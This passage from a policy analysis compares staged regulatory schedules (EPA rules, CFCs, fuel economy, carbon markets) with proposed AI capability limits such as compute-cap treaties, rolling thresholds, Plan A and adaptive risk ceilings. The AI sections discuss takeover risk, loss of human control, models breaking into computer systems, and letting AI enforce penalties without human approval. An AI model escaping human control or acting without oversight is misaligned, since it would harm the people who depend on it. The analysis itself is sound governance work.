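EPA has since looked back at more of its own rules, with limited results. EPA (2014) published four case studies, which covered five regulations (Kopits, McGartland and colleagues, 2014, *Retrospective cost analyses of EPA regulations*), and reported that a shortage of cost data often limited them. A later EPA working paper, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), reviewed studies of 13 significant EPA regulations, but most of those studies examine how companies complied, and only some measure parts of the cost per unit. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) has the largest set of comparisons, 34 from nine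 case studies, and finds a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

Averaging the ratios of forecast to actual cost can make forecasts look exaggerated even when they were right on average. For example, if regulators expect two rules to cost $100 million each, and one costs $50 million and the other $150 million, the forecasts were right on average. But the ratios are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33.

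The studies also can't include a stage that the government dropped before anyone had to comply, because it never had an actual cost. If governments tend to drop the stages that turn out to be expensive, the ones left to study will look cheap. So these results support only a mild suspicion of cost forecasts. For about a quarter of the rules Harrington and colleagues studied, an official who assumed the forecast was inflated would have underestimated the cost.

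### What lobbying changes

The best estimate of how lobbying can affect a staged schedule concerns the Waxman-Markey bill of 2009, which never became law. The bill would have set up tradable permits for American CO2 emissions. It passed the House by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate gave up on its own version a year later. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against the bill, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* from EPIC, a research institute at the University of Chicago.

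Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, combined lobbying records with estimates of how much the bill would raise or lower each listed company's value. Companies that expected to lose lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. Lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 percent according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. Meng and Rode put the expected cost to society at $60 billion, which implies the bill would have been worth about $460 billion.

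Thirteen points is a smaller effect than the usual accounts of lobbying suggest. In emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy*, Meng himself lists other reasons for the defeat: the Democrats lost their 60th Senate vote when Ted Kennedy died, President Obama put health care first, and the Tea Party was gaining strength. The estimate also depends on a model of what would have happened without lobbying, and it covers only one bill.

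A shift of that size could still matter a good deal to a stage that is already law. In the example with P, the industry invests if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 60 percent. Lobbying that lowered the chance from 65 percent to 52 would stop the investment, and the unprepared industry would then have a much better argument for relief. It is unknown whether lobbying against an existing stage works as well as lobbying against a bill. Companies that have already invested to meet a stage would presumably lobby harder for it than companies that only hope to gain from a bill. emLab, Meng's research group, suggests giving free permits to carefully chosen companies to reduce opposition, which the acid rain programme did on a large scale.

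### What permit prices reveal

When President Bush proposed a much tighter sulphur dioxide cap in early 2002, the price of allowances barely moved. Traders apparently didn't expect Congress to pass it, and Congress never did.

Sitarz and colleagues tried to measure such expectations in the EU's carbon market. They ran two versions of a power sector model, one in which companies plan to 2070 and one in which they look ten years ahead and revise their plans every five years. Until 2017, actual prices were close to those in the shortsighted version, staying under €10 a ton for several years. From 2019 they matched the farsighted version, first at €20 to €30 and then, after the EU tightened the cap, at €70 to €90. Financial investors explain little of the rise. In the model, prices increase by less than €10 if investors buy 5 percent of the auctioned allowances.

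This is indirect evidence of credibility. The model can indicate how far ahead companies were looking, but Sitarz and colleagues assume, based on other research, that companies look further ahead when they trust the cap. Companies could also have extended their plans for other reasons, such as pressure from lenders.

The model is perhaps more useful for estimating what happens when a cap loses credibility. In its projections, if companies had become shortsighted again in 2025, the price would have fallen below €30 with no change in the cap, and investment in onshore wind would have dropped to about a third of the best level over the following decade. The remaining cuts would then be steeper, and requests for relief would be easier to justify.

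When gas prices rose tenfold in 2022, Poland proposed freezing the carbon price at €30 or temporarily suspending the EU's emissions trading system. The other governments didn't agree, and in December they settled on a slightly tighter cap than the Commission had asked for. This is a rare example of a schedule surviving a sudden jump in costs, though energy prices had risen mainly because of gas, so a weaker carbon cap would have solved only part of the problem.

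### When the government changes

An election can end a schedule without anybody changing their mind. A president who campaigned against a rule expects to gain by abandoning it, so P is negative for that president. A device that relies on fear of embarrassment or of breaking a promise won't have much effect, and low compliance costs may not help either.

In March 2024 the US EPA adopted limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles, in stages for model years 2027 to 2032. On 12 February 2026 it abolished all its greenhouse gas limits for cars and trucks, along with the 2009 finding they rested on, that these gases endanger public health. Jones (2026), in *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*, reports that the repeal took effect on 20 April and reached back to model year 2012. Carmakers had sold most of the cars from those earlier model years long before the repeal, so the cost of the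 coming stages can't fully explain it.

EPA's case for repealing the limits rests largely on the claim that the Clean Air Act never allowed it to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles. Harvard EELP's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) lists three separate legal grounds for that claim. If the courts accept it, a later administration couldn't restore the limits without a new law. EPA also argued that the limits were costly and futile, according to Harvard EELP, a law programme that tracks these rules. In October a D.C. Circuit panel refused to suspend the repeal while the case continues, as Lotshaw (2026) reported in *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding*. By early November, no court had decided whether the repeal was legal.

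Congress kept the fuel economy standards but removed the penalty for missing them. A July 2025 budget law set the maximum fine at $0.00 and left the rest of the statute and its regulations unchanged, according to Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*. Reuters' *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties* (2025) reported that the government then told carmakers they would owe nothing for any model year back to 2022. Stellantis had paid $190.7 million in penalties in 2024. Because the statute sets the maximum fine at zero, only Congress can raise it. The administration has also proposed lowering the required average for model year 2031 from about 50.4 miles per gallon to 34.5 and ending credit trading between carmakers. Harvard EELP still listed this as a proposal in July 2026.

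A distant stage can have little effect when each government writes its own schedule, as happened with power plants. EPA adopted greenhouse gas rules for them in 2015, replaced those in 2019, and replaced them again in 2024. In September 2026 it removed much of the 2024 version, including a requirement for new gas plants due to start in 2032, according to National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026). EPA based the repeal mostly on cost and feasibility, so a later administration could still try to regulate these emissions again.

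A new government can also restore a stage, as the Biden administration did with the light bulb default, and the HFC total has so far outlasted a change of president. Congress set both of these limits. Stages that an agency sets or has to permit are more exposed to a change of government. The injunction that protects California's older car standards binds only EPA, and Mondaq's *District Court Enjoins EPA From Reclassifying California’s Clean Air Act Waivers* reports that resolutions to cancel those standards were still pending in both houses of Congress in September 2026.

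A long schedule has to last through several elections. If the two American parties were equally likely to win each presidential election, there would be a three in four chance that the party out of the White House at adoption would have held it by the time a stage two elections away arrived. Most new presidents leave most rules alone, so the stage could still hold, but support from both parties at adoption matters a lot. The acid rain law and the HFC law both had that support.

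### What each device achieved

Writing the numbers into a statute mainly made revisions visible, because Congress had to vote openly on each longer delay to the exhaust limits. The cellulosic figures also stayed in the law, but an automatic waiver left them with almost no force.

Escape clauses worked better when the relief expired, as it did every year for methyl bromide and after one year for the exhaust limits. The biofuel waiver required no application and never expired.

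Scheduled reviews seem to have amplified the effect of cost changes on the schedules. They sped up the end of CFCs as substitutes improved, and weakened California's quota when batteries fell short of expectations. A review is therefore a poor way to protect a stage that is proving expensive.

Tradable permits have the best record on timing. The acid rain cap and the HFC total took effect on schedule, and the EU's carbon cap has held so far. But legislators tend to choose permits where many companies can cut pollution at different costs, and those problems may be easier to solve. Tradable credits did little for California's battery cars once one electric car could earn several of them.

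The anti-backsliding clause has clearly worked in one case, air conditioners. Fines worked in the acid rain programme, where they were much higher than the cost of complying. But a legislature can remove fines quickly, as happened with fuel economy.

### Corrections and rewards for delay

A revision can be justified when a stage rests on a bad forecast, because insisting on that stage would waste money. A revision is more likely to be a correction than a reward for delay if someone with no interest in relief confirmed the difficulty, and if companies that had prepared were left no worse off than those that hadn't.

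The 1973 suspension of the exhaust limits does well on both criteria, because suppliers had given warnings and catalysts were required in California. Lowering the cellulosic volumes was also a correction, but EPA went beyond correcting the schedule when it used the shortage of cellulosic fuel to relax quotas for other fuels.

California's 1996 decision is a mixed case. Independent battery experts supported it, but it left little pressure on carmakers. The AI Act's postponement is also mixed, because missing standards may justify a delay but not a lasting exemption for systems sold before the new date.

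Other revisions look much more like rewards. The HFC product delays and the EU's averaging of its 2025 car target both hurt companies that had prepared, and the exhaust amendments of August 1977 are close to a textbook hold-up. The clearest case is the cancellation of fuel-economy fines for model years that were already over. The cancellation couldn't make those cars easier to build, and carmakers that had spent money to comply got nothing back.

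### Schedules that nobody writes about

The cases in the table are famous staged schedules, not a random sample, and schedules often become famous by succeeding spectacularly or ending up in court. Those that companies quietly obey leave few lawsuits or angry letters to study. Schmalensee and Stavins briefly mention one, an EPA trading programme of the 1980s that removed lead from petrol faster than expected and saved about $250 million a year compared with ordinary regulation.

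The count could be badly distorted if researchers write more often about schedules that slip than about those that hold. Suppose that 80 of 100 schedules hold and 20 slip. If researchers write about half of those that slip and a tenth of those that hold, they will have studied ten that slipped and eight that held. More than half of the schedules they studied will have slipped, although the true share is one in five.

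The bias can also run the other way, because legislatures reject many schedules that look too expensive, as the Senate did with Waxman-Markey. The ones that become law are therefore probably cheaper than average. A sample of adopted schedules may overstate how well a strict limit would hold if a legislature passed it in a panic, with little thought about the cost.

For these reasons, the table can't show how likely the next schedule is to hold. Comparisons within a single law or treaty are more reliable, because both stages entered the table through the same selection. They give fairly good evidence that expensive stages slip further than cheap ones under the same legal protection. There is less evidence that a firmer law helps when costs are the same, and most of it comes from air conditioners and HFCs.

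## Proposed schedules for AI capability limits

No government has adopted a schedule of AI capability limits, but several groups have drafted one. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes one of the simpler versions, a worldwide ban on developing AI above an agreed amount of compute. Later proposals add stages. Some raise the ceiling every year, some tie it to tests or estimates of risk, and some approach a ban through a series of less demanding agreements. In the earlier regulatory cases, expensive stages tended to be delayed, and a limit on AI could become expensive within a year or two of adoption.

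### A new size limit every January

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* proposes the plan most like a conventional staged schedule. On 1 January the regulator raises the maximum size of a training run, measured for example in FLOP. By then, companies have registered their plans, including how they expect the new model to behave and what would make them stop training it. All models submitted by 30 June get their results on 31 December, and those that pass can go on sale. A company that rushes to finish in February therefore can't sell its model any sooner than one that finishes in June.

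If no model of the new size passes, the next increase does not happen until one does. Safety researchers get a year with the approved models, partly to write tests for the next size. Models two or three sizes behind the largest need no oversight.

If the regulator approves no model, the limit stays where it is, so inaction favours the strict outcome, as Congress intended with the light bulb default. But a single approved model would raise the limit for everybody. The plan suggests letting companies probe each other's models for faults. A company has good reason to expose faults in a rival's model, unless that model is the last one still likely to pass. If it failed, nobody could train a larger model the following year. The regulator would therefore face the most pressure in a year when every model looked likely to fail.

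The plan doesn't specify the size of the yearly increase. Its acknowledged gaps include improvements made to a model after training and dangerous models that need little compute.

### Four ways to slow American developers

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published four options for American regulation.

The simplest proposal is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their computing power for inference (running existing models for customers) and could not train new ones. Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap until the government can manage something more precise.

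Another proposal would divide each company's computing power by law. At least 70 percent would go to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from other research, the company would have to publish its safety results and most of the code. It could still use the safety share for capability research, but it would bear the full cost of work that benefits its competitors. The safety share would start at about 5 percent and rise once the publication rules work.

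Limiting capability research to a fixed share of a company's chips slows the company less over time if it keeps buying chips. Suppose a company used half of its chips for this research before the rule and may now use 5 percent, a tenfold cut. If its stock of chips triples every year, it can use as many chips for the research as before in about two years. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure capabilities and adjust the shares, so the later stages would depend on whether a regulator is willing to tighten the limits.

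A third possibility is a time lag, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, although they could sell it to the public at once. The rule would slow companies down only a little if models barely improve in nine months, but a great deal if they improve quickly. Lifland and colleagues count this as an advantage, since people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development have little reason to object. The rule would therefore be easiest to adopt before it had held anyone back, but hardest to keep when models were improving quickly, which is when it would matter most.

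The option they consider ideal, if the government could run it well, is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below, say, 1 percent a month. The figure comes from an illustration in which unrestricted development carries a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover, and regulation cuts this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months would together run a risk of

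1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42 percent

Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that this is enormous. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

A risk ceiling rewards companies for finding safer methods, even inefficient ones, while the other options mostly reward waiting. But nobody can check afterwards whether the true risk in a given month was 0.5 percent or 3 percent. A company could therefore get relief from the ceiling by persuading the assessors to lower their estimate, with no change to the law. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to try this.

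The team would start strict limits around the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. The team's median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Its members disagree about whether strict limits would be good today, but all favour trying moderate ones now. One reason they give is that a plan to impose limits later may never be carried out, because the government changes its mind or people agree too late that the point has arrived.

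### Plan A

The same group, AI Futures Project, had published a more ambitious proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. The group calls it a recommendation, and its scenario delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040.

According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the plan begins with countries declaring their computing infrastructure and pausing all new training, then negotiating for a long time before training resumes under shared rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, describes the next stages. The United States and China track down about 98.5 percent of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. From the early 2030s, they raise a ceiling on capability together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they stop at AI that matches the best human experts and use it to work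 on making more powerful systems safe. They lift the remaining limits only once they are confident in the results, perhaps around 2040.

The ceiling rises fairly fast because Plan A treats delay as dangerous too. Astral Codex Ten points to arms control agreements that have ended. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country could also use the hidden 1.5 percent of chips to build a dangerous system in secret, and the project thinks this would take more than a decade.

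Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's main authors, report that the team puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if the plan goes ahead.

### A treaty ban above 10²⁴ FLOP

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, wants a much longer halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, potentially for decades. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve in person each run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site.

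The ban would be costly from its first day, because by mid-2025 companies had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models, but could use no more than 10²³ FLOP to retrain them.

Scher and colleagues outline a six-stage path to the treaty, with no dates. The two governments begin with joint declarations and secure communication channels, then tell each other about large training runs, then negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them. The ban comes in the fourth stage, followed by years of safety research and, eventually, the careful development of superintelligence. The first two stages require the governments to do little more than share information, so completing them would be weak evidence that either would accept the ban.

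### How quickly a compute ceiling bites

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the compute used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. If a ceiling doubled every year, the gap between permitted and attainable compute would widen quickly.

| Years after adoption | Permitted compute | Attainable at 4 times a year | Gap | Attainable at 5 times a year | Gap |
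|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 8 | 125 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 16 | 625 | 39 |

*Compute as a multiple of the amount at adoption*

The gap is easier to interpret as a delay, because a model trained with 39 times as much compute isn't 39 times as useful. At the fivefold rate, unrestricted developers would reach the fourth year's ceiling after about 1.7 years, so companies under the ceiling would be about 2.3 years behind after four years. Each additional year would add six or seven months to the delay. Growth may slow, because chips, electricity and money could all run short, and the ceiling would then cause less delay.

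A ceiling meant to hold capability constant has to fall as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues use, their ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to come down to

10²⁴ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²² FLOP

after three years. After a little more than four, it would reach 10²², the level below which the draft treaty requires no monitoring at all. Sixteen H100s can do that much computing in about a week. At the upper end of the range that Barnett cites, a factor of 60 a year, the ceiling would have to fall to about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP after three years, which the same 16 chips could do in about five minutes. The range is so wide that legislators could not sensibly write the later numbers into a law today.

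This is why the draft treaty also bans research on better algorithms. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

Plan A would require companies to publish their algorithms, in order to weaken the incentive for such research. One critic, commenting below the AI Futures Project announcement, argued that publication would spread the discoveries that make limits on data centres useless. Kokotajlo replied that he was open to stricter rules if governments would support them, but that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The critic has a strong point about compute ceilings. If research continues freely, a government would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers to keep such a ceiling effective,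 and one that finds large data centres hard to regulate is unlikely to manage that.

### Who would pay

Developers and their investors would bear the first costs. The investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November presumably expected it to sell better models every year. The end of CFCs made some chemical plants worthless, but a data centre barred from training new models can still earn income by serving customers. The 70 percent share for customers is partly meant to protect that income.

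Customers would wait longer for better models. They might also lose some privacy under Plan A, which gives governments physical access to the data centres that run most AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, objects that officials could watch nearly everything if most work depends on AI. Kokotajlo answered that surveillance would probably be worse under most alternatives, and that the plan could work with a larger private share.

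A country that limited its own developers could also lose its lead. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China by about four to eight months. If China kept growing at the unrestricted rate while the United States followed the doubling ceiling in the table, China would close that gap in 7 to 16 months. Lifland and colleagues think the real margin is larger, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models. They estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, while Scher and colleagues estimate around six months.

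Lifland and colleagues also argue that slowing down could preserve more of the American lead than racing would, since American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies. If China came close to overtaking anyway, the United States could speed up again. This option is an informal escape clause, and American developers would have a strong incentive to say that China was about to catch up.

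A treaty with China would remove much of that excuse, if China wanted one. The review of Plan A argues that China probably would not, because it is a confident power that leads in batteries, electric cars and many kinds of robot, and may not believe that a gap of a few months in AI threatens it. Kokotajlo conceded that this would make Chinese interest less likely, but added that a narrowing gap would give the United States more reason to want a deal. In 2024 the two governments reached a much smaller agreement to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons, which required neither to give up a commercial product.

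### Money against limits, and employees in favour

AI companies and their investors have already spent heavily on the politics of regulation. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action. These sums went into elections when no capability limit was in force. Developers would have far more to gain from removing a limit that delayed their progress by months.

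Chip makers have a similar interest. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* cites Nvidia, which successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips. Nvidia sells to all the main developers, so it could lose sales under a compute ceiling even if the developers accepted one.

Some people in the AI industry are asking for limits. Shortly before Lifland and colleagues published their options, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei and Pachocki have since made their own proposals.

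The letter is good evidence that many people close to the technology are worried. It is weaker evidence of whether their employers would accept an expensive stage, because the tools it calls for would make pacing possible and cost companies little to develop. Still, a developer could have a commercial reason to want a limit that binds everyone. Each company spends a great deal on training partly because its competitors do, so a common limit would let all of them spend less without falling behind each other. Support for the limit would probably weaken as soon as one company thought it could win without it.

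### How AI differs from exhaust, CFCs and light bulbs

Cheap substitutes helped the ozone treaty and the light bulb standard. Households that couldn't buy old bulbs, for example, bought LEDs. A company that can't train a more capable model has no other product that does the same work, although it may find cheaper ways to use the models it has. A risk ceiling comes closest to creating a market for substitutes, because a developer that invented a safer method could build more capable models than its rivals under the same limit. Nobody can yet say what that method would be or what it would cost.

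AI stages would also be very short. Carmakers had five years to prepare for the 1975 exhaust limits, while the Rolling Thresholds plan changes its limit every 12 months. Fewer elections can disrupt a short schedule, and fewer companies can claim that they built a factory before they knew the rule. But a limit that changes every year gives lobbyists a new decision to influence each time, and the regulator has little time to find out whether the previous stage worked.

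Very few companies can train the most capable models, so a limit on them is much easier to check than one on thousands of factories. But so few companies can also more easily agree to delay preparing for a stage, or jointly warn that it is impossible. If one of them does prepare, its example carries more weight, as Honda's did among carmakers.

The harm from a dangerous AI model may be invisible until it is too late to prevent. Scientists could measure the ozone hole, and anyone in Los Angeles could see the smog. A capability limit is meant to prevent dangerous models from being built, so if it works, its opponents can say the danger was imaginary. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in the summer of 2026 only after their models had broken into real computer systems. A limit that depends on alarm may be strongest just after an incident and weaken as months pass without another.

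A mistake would also be harder to correct than with exhaust limits, because a company could train the forbidden model during a few months of relief, and tightening the limit again would not undo the training.

Having few companies to regulate and compute that is easy to count mostly helps a government detect violations. In the earlier cases, governments usually knew who was complying, but they gave way because of cost. Cost looks like a worse problem for AI than for almost any of those cases, because there is no substitute for the restricted capability, the gap between the limit and what companies could build grows every year, and a foreign rival may be free to ignore the limit.

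### Deciding what to forbid

Plan A explains in detail how the United States and China would watch each other's computing, but says much less about how they would settle disagreements. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is safe, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents threaten each other until China gives in. The critical *AI 2040* review argues that governments sign agreements largely to avoid such contests, and would hesitate to risk their economies on a deal without rules for disputes. Friedman similarly argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, in domestic law, publishing research may help regulators understand it but doesn't give them the legal authority to act or a procedure for deciding cases.

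Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose, that anyone was welcome to suggest a better procedure, and that openness with case-by-case bargaining would still be better than no deal. He may be right about the last point, but a company deciding whether to prepare for a stage needs to know who will set it and how.

Another critic, Séb Krier, worries that the plan would give the deciders too much power, and describes it as an elite choosing which research to permit and creating artificial scarcity. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that regulators would ban only egregiously dangerous research, and that the evidence behind each ban would be public. The scarcity could help the limit last. Rodriguez and Cox write that countries in the scenario cap growth at one doubling a year through tradable compute permits. Companies that owned the permits would have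 a reason to defend the cap, as holders of carbon allowances do.

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues lets a technical body propose new thresholds, but the United States and China can each veto a change. In an emergency, the body's director can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it.

The veto protects the ban well against one government that wants to weaken it, but not against better algorithms. If the ceiling has to fall by a factor of three a year to hold capability constant, either government can loosen the limit in practice by refusing to lower the ceiling. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could tighten a limit over the objections of a minority, but when only two governments vote, neither can outvote the other.

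### A penalty that hurts the country imposing it

Plan A's main commitment device is a threat to destroy computing power. The United States would put its data centres where China could easily strike them, such as in Mongolia, and China would put its own within American reach, such as in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other regularly gave permission. If either country broke the deal, both would lose their data centres.

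Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own in return, and the United States might already have copied its new model elsewhere. Destroying the chips would not be enough, because a country with its factories and robots intact could soon build more. China would therefore have to accept the loss of much of its own economy to punish a violation that had already happened, which is an extreme case of time inconsistency.

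A collapse of the deal would become more dangerous each year. In the scenario, total compute increases about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while the limits restrict its use. Forethought uses the project's estimate that ten times more compute makes a runaway acceleration of AI research five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an acceleration that would have taken a year could take two weeks. In 2040, it could take less than a day.

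Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the penalty without human approval. This would remove the risk that people hesitate to impose it, but a mistake by the systems would be a worse problem. Forethought also makes a more practical suggestion, that governments could first limit the building of chips and data centres and let capability rise slowly through better software, so that less unused computing power would accumulate while the limit is in force. However, software is easier to steal than a data centre, and models improved in this way may be harder to monitor.

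### Pauses that never end

Many people who might accept a temporary limit fear it would become permanent. A commenter on *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* expects a regulator to block new models indefinitely as they approach superintelligence, because by then every model will be at least somewhat dangerous. *Rolling Thresholds* argues that a published timetable and a record of approvals would make this less likely, and that the worst outcome is delay, since the plan eventually frees models of every size from oversight.

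That answer fails in the case the commenter has in mind. Restrictions on a model size end only when companies have moved two or three sizes beyond it. If no model passes, companies can't move on, so the restrictions on the current size stay too. A time limit on the postponement would fix this, but it would also let a larger model go ahead when none of the smaller ones had passed.

Scher and colleagues accept a halt that could last for decades and suggest conditions for ending it, such as a years-long record of solving safety problems and broad agreement that the methods work. Those conditions would reassure people who fear a premature end, but would give developers little idea of when they could train again. No company could meet the conditions alone, and the two governments would have to agree that they had been met.

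## Fixed dates or adjustable limits

Any change to a schedule of fixed numbers is a revision of the rule, even if it corrects an obvious mistake. An adaptive limit changes with new evidence through a known procedure, so a government can hold or loosen it without breaking the rule. That could make an adaptive limit more credible, provided that the changes follow the evidence.

### A speed limit that follows the evidence

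*Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, gives a theoretical argument for adjustable limits. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot undo what it has done. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. Using it on a larger scale reveals more about it but risks permanent harm. Waiting also helps people learn, because some side effects take time to appear, but it postpones the benefits.

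The company always knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it gets an outsized share of the gains or bears too little of the harm. The regulator can tax the company, subsidise it, or forbid it to go beyond a certain level.

An adaptive speed limit is a cap that the regulator sets for each period, using what it has learned by then. The company may never exceed the cap and pays nothing as long as it stays within it. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself.

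No rule guarantees society more in the worst case than the speed limit, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk (Theorem 1). The regulator can't guarantee more than it would achieve by running the technology itself, because the company may have no extra information to contribute. The speed limit guarantees at least that much. If the company goes slower than the cap, it has either had bad news or thinks it worth waiting for more information, and when even a company that likes risk chooses to be cautious, society benefits too. A tax doesn't guarantee this, because a company that expects a large enough private gain will pay it and go ahead.

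Theorem 2 is about whether the regulator would still want to follow the rule later. Any other rule with the same guarantee needs the same cap, and it can't make operating at the cap more expensive than operating below it. It could still differ by rewarding the company for scaling all the way up to the cap. But the regulator would later want to cancel that reward, because it might tempt a company with bad news to carry on. A plain cap contains nothing to cancel, so it is the only rule with this guarantee that is also time-consistent. (The proof assumes a finite number of technology levels.)

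"Time-consistent" here means only that the regulator can never find another rule that does at least as well against every possible company and better against some. A regulator that felt sure it was dealing with one kind of company might still prefer a different rule.

A bigger limitation is that the model's regulator wants exactly what is best for society and moves the cap only when it learns something about the technology. It doesn't worry about votes or jobs at a particular company. The model also doesn't require companies to invest before a limit applies, so they can't force the regulator to delay or relax the limit by failing to prepare.

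The adaptive limit is credible in the model because it never requires the regulator to act against its current judgement. In several of the earlier cases, lobbying or an election changed that judgement. A regulator that had adopted the industry's view could follow an adaptive limit faithfully and still keep raising it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them.

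### When a fixed cap and an adaptive one differ

Suppose a government caps capability at level 1 this year and has to choose between level 1 and level 2 for next year. Moving to level 2 would bring society a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 30 if it is dangerous. Today the chance that it is dangerous is 40 percent. A fixed cap of 2 is then worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6

compared with staying at 1, so the better fixed cap is 1, which is worth 0. If a year of research will reveal whether level 2 is dangerous, an adaptive cap can rise only when the answer is reassuring. It is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6.

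The two caps differ only if new information could change the decision. In this example, moving to level 2 is worthwhile once the chance of danger falls below 25 percent. If a year of research could bring it down to 30 percent at best, the adaptive cap would stay at 1, the same result as fixing the cap at 1 by law.

Lobbying can be added to the example. Let r be the chance that the regulator raises the adaptive cap even though the research has shown danger. Let f be the chance that the government abandons the fixed cap of 1 and moves to 2 without waiting for the research. Then

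value of the adaptive cap = 6 − 12r

value of the fixed cap = −6f

Even if the fixed cap is certain to hold, the adaptive cap is better until r exceeds one half. If lobbying works equally well against both, the adaptive cap is better at any value of r below 1. So the fixed cap is the better choice only if it is much harder to break than the adaptive cap. However, the example leaves out preparation, and companies may prepare more thoroughly for a limit they can rely on.

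### Promising a limit on risk and a limit on delay

An adaptive limit may have to stay strict for longer than a government can accept. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator that makes two promises. One, as in the AI Futures Project's preferred option, is a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The other is a deadline under which no new level of capability arrives more than 12 months late, which is roughly how long the project thinks a rival would need to catch up if the leading developers stopped.

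In the model, a developer divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later AI system less dangerous. Nobody knows how much a month of safety research helps, and the regulator has to commit to a rule before finding out.

Gan applies this to the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Without any safety knowledge, operating the last model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which means about a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. The ceiling for three leading developers together is 0.0492 a month. Safety research therefore has to halve the danger

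log₂(2.82 / 0.0492) ≈ 5.8 times

If all the computing power goes to safety research, one halving takes about 2.9 months at the productivity Gan takes as his starting point, which he calls the fitted productivity. The 5.8 halvings take 17.2 months before rounding. The time available is the original 18 months plus the permitted delay of 12, or 30 months. The smallest productivity at which both promises could hold is therefore

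17.2 / 30 ≈ 0.57

of the fitted value. At half the fitted value, the halvings would take more than 34 months, and no rearrangement of the work would help.

Even 0.57 is optimistic, because a developer that devotes everything to safety research never builds the next model. In Gan's workable plan, the developer does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development path one year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research that would have needed half of it needs only an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. This plan fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At 0.69, the risk of catastrophe over the whole period is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years.

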